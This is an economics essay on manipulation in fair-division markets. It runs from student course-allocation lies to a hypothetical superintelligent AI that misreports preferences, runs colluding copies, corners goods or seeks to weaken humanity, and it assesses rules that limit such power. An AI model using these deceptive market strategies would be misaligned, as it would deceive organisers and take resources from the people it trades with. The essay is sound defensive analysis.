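One of the lies at the Ivy League school was very simple. Suppose Alice and Bob both want the last seat in a popular computer science course. Alice wants to take the course and also do independent research with her advisor. She prefers the research, which is free because places are unlimited. Bob's second choice is an economics course that is cheap but already full.

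If Bob doesn't get the computer science seat, he will buy economics instead, and that course will have one student too many. The algorithm can fill the courses exactly only by giving Bob the computer science seat, so it lowers Alice's budget below his, even if she started with more. The original envy rule doesn't prevent this, because Alice prefers her research place to Bob's seat and so does not envy him.

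Now suppose Alice claims to prefer computer science to research. She then appears to envy Bob whenever he gets the seat, and the rule forbids that outcome if she started with a larger budget than his. Her chance of getting the seat goes up, and she keeps her research place because it is free. This lie never hurts her, so she needs to know almost nothing about the other students. It works because of the rule that the designers added to discourage lying.

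Budish and colleagues had worked on the project for more than a year without predicting this lie from their analysis of the algorithm.

The repair changes what counts as envy. The algorithm now compares Alice's schedule with every schedule she could build from Bob's courses and the courses priced at zero. An honest Alice would rather have computer science and research than research alone, so she now counts as envying Bob and gets the protection she previously had to lie to get. At the Ivy League school, this reduced the number of profitable lies from 15 to 1 when the student knew the others' reports, and from 11 to none when the student knew only the types.

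A rarer kind of lie can still help a student after the repair. A student who wants only the computer science seat can claim that the full economics course is her second choice. If she lost the seat, her claimed demand would overfill economics, so the algorithm tends to adjust budgets in her favour. Budish and colleagues suspect that this lie could work even if budgets were purely random. Her false demand would raise the price of economics slightly, which might leave a rival who wants both courses unable to afford computer science. They could not test this because the older algorithm with purely random budgets was too slow.

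Alice gains from her lie about research because a tiny change in budgets decides who gets a whole seat. This is hardly market power in the usual sense, since one student among 500 has almost no influence on prices. The allocation of whole seats explains how students could gain 8.5 percent on average, when an AI with one of 100 budgets gained only 0.01 percent by lying about land and electricity.

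### How strong the evidence is

Budish and his co-author Abraham Othman are founding directors of Cognomos, the company that sells this technology to universities, so they have a commercial interest in showing that students have little reason to lie. But they also published a flaw in the first version of their own mechanism. Outsiders would find it hard to repeat the work. Bissias, Cousins and colleagues (*Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms*, 2025) knew of no public implementation of Course Match, the earlier commercial system, and no large public dataset for evaluating it.

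The search could also have missed lies because it changed one weight at a time, relied on five draws to choose each step, and treated students' reports as their true preferences. The results also may not extend to other markets. Budish and colleagues mention a 2015 experiment in which 17 students ranked one another as teammates. An adapted version of the equal-budget method was easier to manipulate there than an adapted version of Harvard's draft.

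The recent paper *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* proposes a protection that works even if profitable lies are easy to find. The overall mix of reports is rounded to a point on a randomly chosen grid, and prices are calculated from the rounded mix, so one person's lie usually doesn't change the prices. As the market grows, the probability that every participant does best by being honest, whatever the others report, approaches 100 percent.

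In *Fairness and incentives in combinatorial assignment* (Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova, 2026), the organiser describes a large "reference" population in advance and chooses a fair division for it. If the actual reports resemble that population closely enough, nobody can gain much by lying, even someone who knows all the other reports.

Both methods would work against a small participant, even a superintelligent one, but would help little against a large one. An AI with half the budgets could by itself move the mix of reports to a different grid point or away from the reference population.

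### Skill in bargaining

AI agents already differ in another economic skill, bargaining. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate over real products, including cars and houses. When a weak model bought from DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, its user paid 1 to 2 percent more than if both sides had used DeepSeek-R1. When a weak model was the seller, its user received 7 to 14 percent less. Larger versions of the same model also got better terms than smaller ones. Tomašev and colleagues add that AI agents may negotiate far more often than people do, which could widen such gaps.

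Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found a similar advantage with real belongings. The company gave 69 employees a $100 budget each and had its Claude models trade for them. On average, Opus 4.5 sold the same item for $2.68 more than the smaller Haiku 4.5 did and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The employees didn't notice the difference, giving Opus's deals an average rating of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

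Models with greater general ability do not always negotiate better terms. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The more capable of two OpenAI models secured a larger share of the gains. This pattern did not hold across companies, and Alibaba's best model was the weakest seller, keeping only 27 percent of the gains. Ability did more to increase the total gains. The top models captured 98.9 percent of the possible gains before counting the cost of delay, compared with 91.0 percent for the most basic models.

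*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) suggests one reason why a capable AI may not profit from its abilities. The models in its experiments correctly inferred what the other side wanted but made concessions without getting much in return. An AI with this weakness might have precise information about humanity's preferences and still fail to exploit it.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about equal-income markets, where nobody haggles. They also used older models that newer ones have surpassed, and a superintelligent AI would presumably not share the older models' weaknesses.

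### From students to a superintelligent participant

Complexity looks like a poor defence against a superintelligent participant. A crude search found a lie that the market's designers had missed. A superintelligent AI could change many parts of its report at once, test each version thousands of times, and study the organiser's code or reconstruct it from past results. The low numbers after the repair come from one simple method, and a better method might find more.

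How much such an AI could gain without a large share of the budgets depends on whether the goods can be divided. If land and electricity can be divided as finely as anyone likes, an AI with one budget in a million would gain almost nothing by lying about its preferences, unless it wanted something that few others did. Orbital slots or individual mines would be more like course seats, which can't be split, so a clever lie about how much it values them could gain it much more.

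Each simulated student in the experiment had one budget and lied while everyone else's report stayed the same, so the experiment did not measure what a large participant could gain. An AI with half of the budgets could move prices directly, and the contested envy rule would not prevent this. In the linear example, neither good is free when the AI tells its best lie, so the rule only requires that nobody envies anyone, which is already the case.

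The experiment also did not test students who lied together. If one model wrote the reports for 50 of the 500 students, it could choose which of them should compete for a popular seat and have the others make false claims to help those students.

Organisers can search for profitable manipulations before a market opens and fix the flaws they find, as Budish and colleagues did. But if a participant can search better than the organisers, some profitable lies will probably remain.

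## Rules that limit market power and what they cost

An organiser could use a rule under which no one can gain by lying, instead of repairing flaws one at a time. Such rules exist, but in small markets they all either waste something or risk leaving someone with almost nothing.

### What no rule can achieve

The economist Leonid Hurwicz showed in 1972 that in small economies participants can sometimes profit by lying to any competitive market, as Andersson, Svensson and Ehlers (2014) recount in *Least Manipulable Envy-free Rules in Economies with Indivisibilities*. Later theorems cover all efficient rules, whether or not they use prices. Serizawa and Weymark (2002), in *Efficient Strategy-Proof Exchange and Minimum Consumption Guarantees*, proved that no rule can do all of the following:

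- It picks an efficient allocation for every set of reported preferences.
- It never lets anyone gain by misreporting.
- It guarantees every participant some fixed minimum bundle, however small.

The theorem applies to rules that must work for all "classical" preferences. In the published version (2003), these preferences are continuous, strictly convex (a mixture of two equally good bundles is better than either) and monotonic (more is better).

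The equal-income market is efficient for the reported preferences and guarantees everyone a minimum, so someone must be able to gain by lying about theirs. A rule that always gives one participant the whole pool is efficient and gives nobody a reason to lie, but the others get nothing. *Strategy-proofness and Pareto-efficiency in quasi-linear exchange economies* (Goswami, Mitra and Sen, 2014) proves that, with two participants, every efficient rule that gives nobody a reason to lie is dictatorial in this sense. The proof is for a particular class of preferences in which one good works like money, and the result also holds for any wider class.

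*Efficient and strategy-proof allocation mechanisms* (2017) helps explain why efficiency restricts allocation rules so tightly. It considers preferences for which a participant's ideal proportions of goods depend only on prices. An efficient allocation determines the prices, and the prices determine each participant's proportions. If these differ enough between participants, only one way of scaling the bundles uses up the pool of goods exactly. An efficient rule can therefore choose only the prices, and any report that affects the allocation must also affect the prices.

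Linear values are not strictly convex, so Serizawa and Weymark's theorem doesn't cover them. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012) proved in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division* that when two participants have linear values, no rule that is immune to lying can guarantee both of them more than three quarters of what the market would give them if both were honest.

To see why, suppose the pool contains 1,002 goods. Humanity values one of them at 1,001 and the rest at 1 each, while the AI values every good at 1. If both report their values honestly, the market gives humanity its favourite and the AI the other 1,001 goods. A rule that guaranteed each side nine tenths of its market utility must give the AI about nine tenths of those 1,001 goods, including at least nine tenths of one of them.

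Suppose this good is really worth 1,001 to the AI. If both sides were honest, the market would give each its favourite and half of the rest, worth 1,501 to that side. But by claiming to like everything equally, the AI could still get nine tenths of everything except humanity's favourite, which would be worth about 1,800 to it. To remove the reason to lie, the rule would have to give an honest AI 1,800 and, by the same reasoning, give humanity 1,800 too, but the pool is too small for both. If the share were three quarters instead of nine tenths, each side would need about 1,500, which the pool can just provide. This three-quarters limit falls towards one half as the number of participants grows.

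### Equal division and preset swaps

Equal division does not depend on reports, so nobody can gain by lying. It gives each side 35 percent less utility than the honest market in the linear example and 18 percent less in the Cobb-Douglas example.

It also doesn't help an honest participant, because the market already guarantees at least as much. If the AI would have told its best lie in the linear example, equal division removes the AI's profit, but humanity gets none of it. Equal division helps only people who would have described their own tastes badly. A large AI could still get more by obtaining extra shares or, if private trade is allowed afterwards, by making take-it-or-leave-it offers.

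Adding fixed exchanges to a rule can recover some of the gains from trade. *Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2017) proved that if a rule divides all of a set of indivisible goods between two players, and players can't gain by lying, then it has two components. Players choose their favourite from a fixed list of bundles, and the rule offers them fixed exchanges that go ahead only if both players benefit.

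Fixed exchanges also work for divisible goods. Suppose the organiser gives the AI and humanity half of everything each, then offers to swap all of humanity's electricity for all of the AI's land. The swap happens only if both agree, and neither can change its terms, so each does best to answer honestly. In the linear example both accept, and each gets 10, the same as in a market where both are honest.

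With Cobb-Douglas preferences, both would refuse this swap, since a bundle with only one good is worthless to them. The ideal offer would be 30 percent of the electricity for 30 percent of the land. A swap of 10 percent for 10 percent would still capture half the gains from trade.

The organiser has to guess good terms without asking the participants. If refusal led to a better offer, the AI would gain by refusing. The AI might also influence the terms in advance, for instance by supplying the forecasts the organiser uses to set them.

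### Scaling bundles down

Cole and colleagues proposed a rule that does use reports, called the Partial Allocation mechanism. The organiser first calculates the ordinary market outcome, then works out what the others would have received if a given participant had been absent. With equal budgets, that participant keeps only the fraction

*f* = (product of the others' utilities when it is present) / (product of the others' utilities when it is absent)

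of each good in its market bundle. The organiser discards the rest.

In the linear example, humanity gets a utility of 10 when the AI is present and would get 13 if it had the whole pool. The AI therefore keeps 10/13, or 77 percent, of the electricity. Humanity keeps 77 percent of the land for the same reason, and each side ends up with a utility of 7.69.

If the AI copies humanity's values, the market gives it a bundle worth 11.05 and leaves humanity with 6.5. The AI may then keep only 6.5/13, or half, of its bundle, which is worth about 5.5. Its final utility is its market utility times humanity's, divided by 13, and it can't influence the 13. The market already maximises the product of the two utilities when both reports are true, so the AI can't gain by lying.

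Cole and colleagues show that the discarded goods work like payments. On a logarithmic scale, they match the payments in a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, where each bidder pays for the loss it causes others.

Participants with equal budgets each keep at least half of their market utility when there are two of them, and at least 1/*e*, or about 37 percent, however many there are. The proof uses the fact that when one participant leaves, the percentage gains of the others add up to at most 100 percent. The product of the others' utilities grows most when these gains are equal, and even then by a factor of less than *e*. With a single good and 100 participants, the organiser would discard 63 percent of the good, although equal division would waste none of it.

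Partial allocation can therefore leave humanity worse off than the AI's lie would. In the Cobb-Douglas example, each side keeps 61 percent of a bundle worth 0.606 of the pool's value, which leaves it with 0.37. Humanity would get 0.5 from equal division and 0.548 from a market in which the AI lies. With two participants, partial allocation gives each side a fraction of the pool's value equal to the product of the fractions the two sides would get in an honest market. If those two fractions are equal, each must exceed 71 percent for partial allocation to beat equal division.

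*The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* (Bei, Tao and colleagues, 2023) describes a milder version for linear values, which raises *f* to a power *c* between 0 and 1. Lying can then multiply a participant's utility by at most 2^(1 − *c*), and everyone keeps at least *e*^(−*c*) of their market utility. If *c* is one half, lying multiplies utility by at most 1.41, and everyone keeps at least 61 percent of their market utility. The paper also proves that no rule without randomness can guarantee everyone more than 71 percent with the same limit on lying.

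A mild version can be enough to make honesty the AI's best choice. In the linear example, any *c* of at least 0.3 does this, and at 0.3 each side gets 9.2 out of a possible 10. But other tastes would require a different *c*, and the organiser doesn't know the tastes in advance.

#### How copies defeat it

Partial allocation protects against participants who lie separately. Suppose two AI copies want only electricity and two people want only land. If everyone is honest, the market assigns each copy half of the electricity, but the copy keeps only half of that share because the other copy would have had all the electricity if this one were absent. Together, the copies end up with half of the electricity.

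If one copy instead claims to want only land, the other gets all the electricity and keeps it, because nobody else appears to want any. This doubles the copies' combined holding of electricity, the good they want, and cuts each person's share of the land from 25 to 15 percent. The copy that lied gets no electricity, but that doesn't matter if the copies share a goal.

The rule also means that an honest participant is no longer guaranteed a minimum utility. If the AI in the linear example copies humanity's values, humanity gets a bundle worth 3.25, half of what equal division would give it. The AI loses 2.2 units of utility by doing this, so a self-interested AI wouldn't do it, but one that wanted to weaken humanity might.

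Finally, the discarded goods have to stay discarded. Brânzei and colleagues think this requirement makes the rule unusable in many real settings. If participants expected to bargain over the leftovers later, they would account for that in their reports. An organiser would also have to guard unused land or galaxies from an AI that wanted them.

### Letting each participant buy only one good

An AI with linear values profits from cheap electricity because it can spend the savings on land. A second rule from Cole and colleagues, called Strong Demand Matching, prevents this by giving each participant part of a single good. Every good starts at a price equal to one budget. The organiser then raises the prices of goods that too many participants want, until each participant can spend their whole budget on one of the goods that give them the most utility per token.

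In the linear example, the AI gets all the electricity and humanity gets all the land, as in a market where both are honest about their preferences. If the AI pretended to prefer land, it would get half the land and no electricity.

If every good costs at least *k* budgets in an honest market, the rule gives each participant at least *k*/(*k* + 1) of their honest-market utility. It therefore suits markets with far more participants than goods. Cole and colleagues mention the Czech privatisation of the early 1990s, in which over 90 percent of those eligible bought vouchers and used them to bid for shares in 1,491 firms.

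Limiting each party to one good would work badly for two parties dividing a thousand goods. It is also useless for people who need a combination of goods, such as land and water. Several AI copies could still divide the goods among themselves, with one taking electricity while another bid for land.

### Prices from other people's reports

If participants lie to change the prices they pay, the organiser could calculate each participant's prices without using that participant's report. *A Dominant Strategy, Double Clock Auction with Estimation-Based Tâtonnement* (Loertscher and Mezzetti, 2019) applies this idea to a market where people buy and sell one good for money.

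Their auction raises a price for buyers and lowers a price for sellers. Traders can reduce the quantity they want to trade but can't increase it, and those who reach zero can't re-enter. The organiser estimates the market-clearing price using only information from traders who have dropped out. When both prices reach the estimate, trade begins at that price. If one side still wants to trade more than the other, its members compete in a further auction. Nobody can gain by bidding insincerely, and the organiser never has to subsidise trade. Some worthwhile trades don't happen, but under certain conditions the expected percentage loss shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* as the number of traders *n* grows.

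With two parties, only one report is left to set each party's prices, which is too little information. In the linear example, humanity's report alone would set the AI's prices at 4.62 for electricity and 15.38 for land, and the AI would take all the electricity and 35 percent of the land. The AI's report would set the reverse prices for humanity, which would take all the land and 35 percent of the electricity. Together they would claim 135 percent of each good. The organiser could scale both bundles down until they fit, but the scaling would depend on the reports, so a party might again gain by lying.

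With 100 separate participants, the problem nearly disappears. If half have the AI's Cobb-Douglas tastes and half have humanity's, leaving out one report hardly changes the prices, and total demand exceeds supply by only 0.4 percent. But if the first 50 participants are copies of one AI, each copy's prices depend partly on what the other copies report. The organiser could ignore all 50 reports when setting any copy's prices, but that would bring back the two-party problem.

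### Trading posts

In a trading post, participants divide their tokens among the goods instead of reporting their preferences, and each gets a share of a good equal to its share of the tokens bid on it. Brânzei and colleagues point out that this limits a participant's influence. In the ordinary market, a false report can change how others spend their money and move the price of a good that the liar doesn't buy. In a trading post, a participant can affect a good's price only by bidding on it, and doing so doesn't change anyone else's bids.

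For all concave utilities, including the three kinds of preferences in the examples, average utility (measured by Nash welfare) in any equilibrium is provably at least half of what it would be in an honest market. For Leontief preferences, the loss is practically zero if the organiser requires a tiny minimum bid, although it can be very large in the ordinary market.

The proof works like the earlier one for misreporting with linear values. A participant can always take back its tokens and bid for a smaller version of its honest bundle. Doing so raises that bundle's price by at most one budget.

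In the linear example, a trading post helps humanity considerably. If humanity bids in proportion to its values, with 2.3 tokens on electricity and 7.7 on land, it gets at least 6.5 whatever the AI does. Humanity can bid this way without knowing anything about the AI. The AI can limit humanity to 6.5 only by copying its bids, which would leave the AI with 6.5 too. The AI's best response is to bid in proportion to its own values, and each side then gets 8.4.

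But humanity can end up with less than equal division would give it if it behaves like a price-taker in a trading post. If it puts all its tokens on land, the AI can buy all the electricity with a tiny bid and use the rest of its tokens to get half of the land. The AI then gets 11.5 and humanity gets 5. To be protected in a trading post, people need to know how to bid, while in the ordinary market they only need to know their own tastes and report them honestly.

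The table compares these rules by the fraction of the pool that humanity would find as good as the bundle it receives. The AI acts in its own interest in every row except the first.

| Rule | Linear | Cobb-Douglas | Leontief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market, both honest | 77% | 61% | 67% |
| Market, the AI tells its best lie | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| Equal division | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Preset swap on ideal terms | 77% | 61% | 67% |
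| Partial allocation | 59% | 37% | 44% |
| Trading post, in equilibrium | 64% | 58% | 67% |

With Cobb-Douglas preferences, a trading post gives the AI the same options as the ordinary market, because reporting a fixed budget share for a good is the same as bidding that share on it. Humanity does better in the last row than in the second only because it also bids strategically.

Brânzei and colleagues point out that trading posts can also have no equilibrium. As in the ordinary market, the only participant who wants a good can always gain by spending a little less on it, but here a participant who bids zero loses the good.

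### Caps, shared budgets and rival AIs

An organiser could also limit size directly, for instance by capping how much one participant may spend on a good. But such a cap works in the wrong direction against misreporting. In the Cobb-Douglas example, an honest AI would spend 8 tokens on electricity, and it profits by misreporting and spending only 6. A cap of 6 would allow the misreport but prevent the AI from spending the honest amount, so it would require the AI's most profitable behaviour.

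Caps on holdings work much better against cornering. In the earlier water example, the AI profited by buying all 80 units and reselling only 50. If it could own no more than 20 units, a quarter of the supply, that profit would disappear. The other owners would sell their 60 units, and the AI would earn most by selling all of its own at the old price of 20. Such a cap works only if the organiser knows who really owns what. Salomon, for example, evaded the Treasury's 35 percent limit by bidding in its customers' names.

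Giving each decision-maker one budget, however many copies it runs, stops it from gaining market power by making copies, but would be unfair to copies with moral claims of their own. The rule is also hard to apply to AI assistants. If a million people used the same model to write their reports, treating the model as one decision-maker would give them one budget to share. Giving each user a budget would be fair to them, but the model could then coordinate a million budgets.

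Splitting the AI side into rivals can greatly limit its market power without changing its total budget. Suppose two separate AIs have 5 tokens each and the linear values from the earlier example. If both are honest, each gets half of the electricity. If one moves a token to land, its share of the electricity falls from 5/10 to 4/9, so it loses 0.56 units of utility, and it gains one eleventh of the land, worth 0.27 units. Each AI therefore does best by being honest as long as the other is, and humanity gets the full 10. A single AI lost no electricity when it moved tokens because nobody else was bidding for electricity.

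Rivalry between two AIs protected humanity less with Cobb-Douglas preferences, where humanity still lost 3.6 percent. In both cases, the protection depends on the AIs acting separately. For example, if the two AIs with linear preferences each spent 2.3 tokens on electricity and 2.7 on land, humanity would be back at 6.5. Separately owned AIs might collude, and copies with the same goal would have no reason to compete.

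### Shares that nobody can sell

The 2026 proposal to forbid transfers of shares in space resources would bar holders from selling their shares, using them as collateral, or leasing them for a thousand years. The law already contains similar restrictions, such as bans on selling organs and US rules against signing away Social Security benefits.

The restriction would stop a rich AI from buying everyone's shares and protect people from a single bad decision with permanent consequences. But it would lose the same gains from trade as equal division does. The proposal's author doubts that the resources would go unused, since owners could at least mine them and send the output home.

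If owners can sell that output, many of the gains from trade return, but so does some market power. An AI could buy most of this year's output and resell part of it at a higher price. The damage would be easier to contain than after a sale of the shares themselves, because the owners would still have next year's output and would know to charge more for it. Contracts would have to be short, because a promise to deliver all output for a thousand years is effectively a lease.

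An AI might also control the resources without owning any. If most people hired the same system to run their mines, it could hold back output across millions of shares. The ban would have to cover control as well as ownership, and control is harder to define and check.

### How far manipulability can fall

No efficient rule with a guaranteed minimum eliminates all gains from lying, so researchers have asked how small those gains can be under a fair rule.

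Andersson and colleagues studied the division of indivisible objects and a sum of money, as when housemates divide rooms and rent. They found that under any envy-free rule, a participant can gain at most the difference between its best envy-free allocation and the one it receives, and can come as close to this limit as it likes. A rule that reduces one participant's possible gain must therefore increase someone else's. If money adds to utility at a constant rate, some envy-free rule makes the largest possible gain the same for everyone. Replicating the participants and objects doesn't help here, although it does in markets for divisible goods.

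For a divisible resource that varies from place to place, such as a strip of land, Huang and colleagues report that no envy-free rule is immune to lying, even with two participants. Bei and colleagues found an envy-free rule for dividing such a resource between two participants that limits a liar's gain to a factor of 4/3, compared with at least 3/2 for the equal-income market.

Each of the two participants marks the point that splits the strip into halves of equal value to them. The one whose mark is further west gets everything west of it, and the other gets everything east of their own mark. The rule then divides the stretch between the marks so that each gets at least half of its value to them. An honest participant therefore gets half of the strip's value plus at least half of the middle stretch's. A participant who lies can get at most half of the strip's value plus all of the middle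 stretch's, and the middle stretch is worth at most half of the strip to them. In the worst case, lying raises their share from three quarters of the strip's value to all of it.

A rule with a lower worst case can still allow more harm in some markets. Suppose the strip consists of the electricity followed by the land from the linear example. Under this rule, an honest AI gets a utility of 8.8 and humanity gets 10.4. By reporting humanity's values as its own, the AI raises its utility to 11.05, a gain of 26 percent, and reduces humanity's to 6.5. The same lie gained the AI only 10.5 percent in the equal-income market. The rule also gives up efficiency. Bei and colleagues left open whether any envy-free rule for two could have a worst case below 4/3.

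Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, proved the clearest lower limit, though for a different problem, in which a rule divides a public budget among projects. Voters name the projects they approve of, and a voter's utility is the fraction of the budget that goes to those projects. Brandl and others had already proved that no efficient rule that is immune to lying can guarantee every voter more than zero utility.

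The Nash rule, which maximises the product of the voters' utilities just as the equal-income market does, has an incentive ratio of 2. Aziz and colleagues proved that no rule in any of the following groups can do better:

- Rules that satisfy "average fair share". If a group of voters all approve of some project, the group's average utility must be at least its fraction of the electorate.
- Rules that maximise a sum of strictly concave functions of the voters' utilities.
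- Efficient rules that spend at least a proportional share of the budget on projects approved by someone in each group of voters, and that meet three basic technical conditions.

Three other well-known rules do much worse, with incentive ratios that grow in proportion to the number of voters or projects. In simulations, voters could manipulate the Nash rule in almost every election, but they never gained much.

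This limit doesn't carry over directly to electricity and land, because money spent on a public project benefits everyone who approves of it, while humans can't use a hectare that goes to the AI. Within budget division, however, giving up efficiency would not lower the limit of 2 for a rule that kept average fair share.
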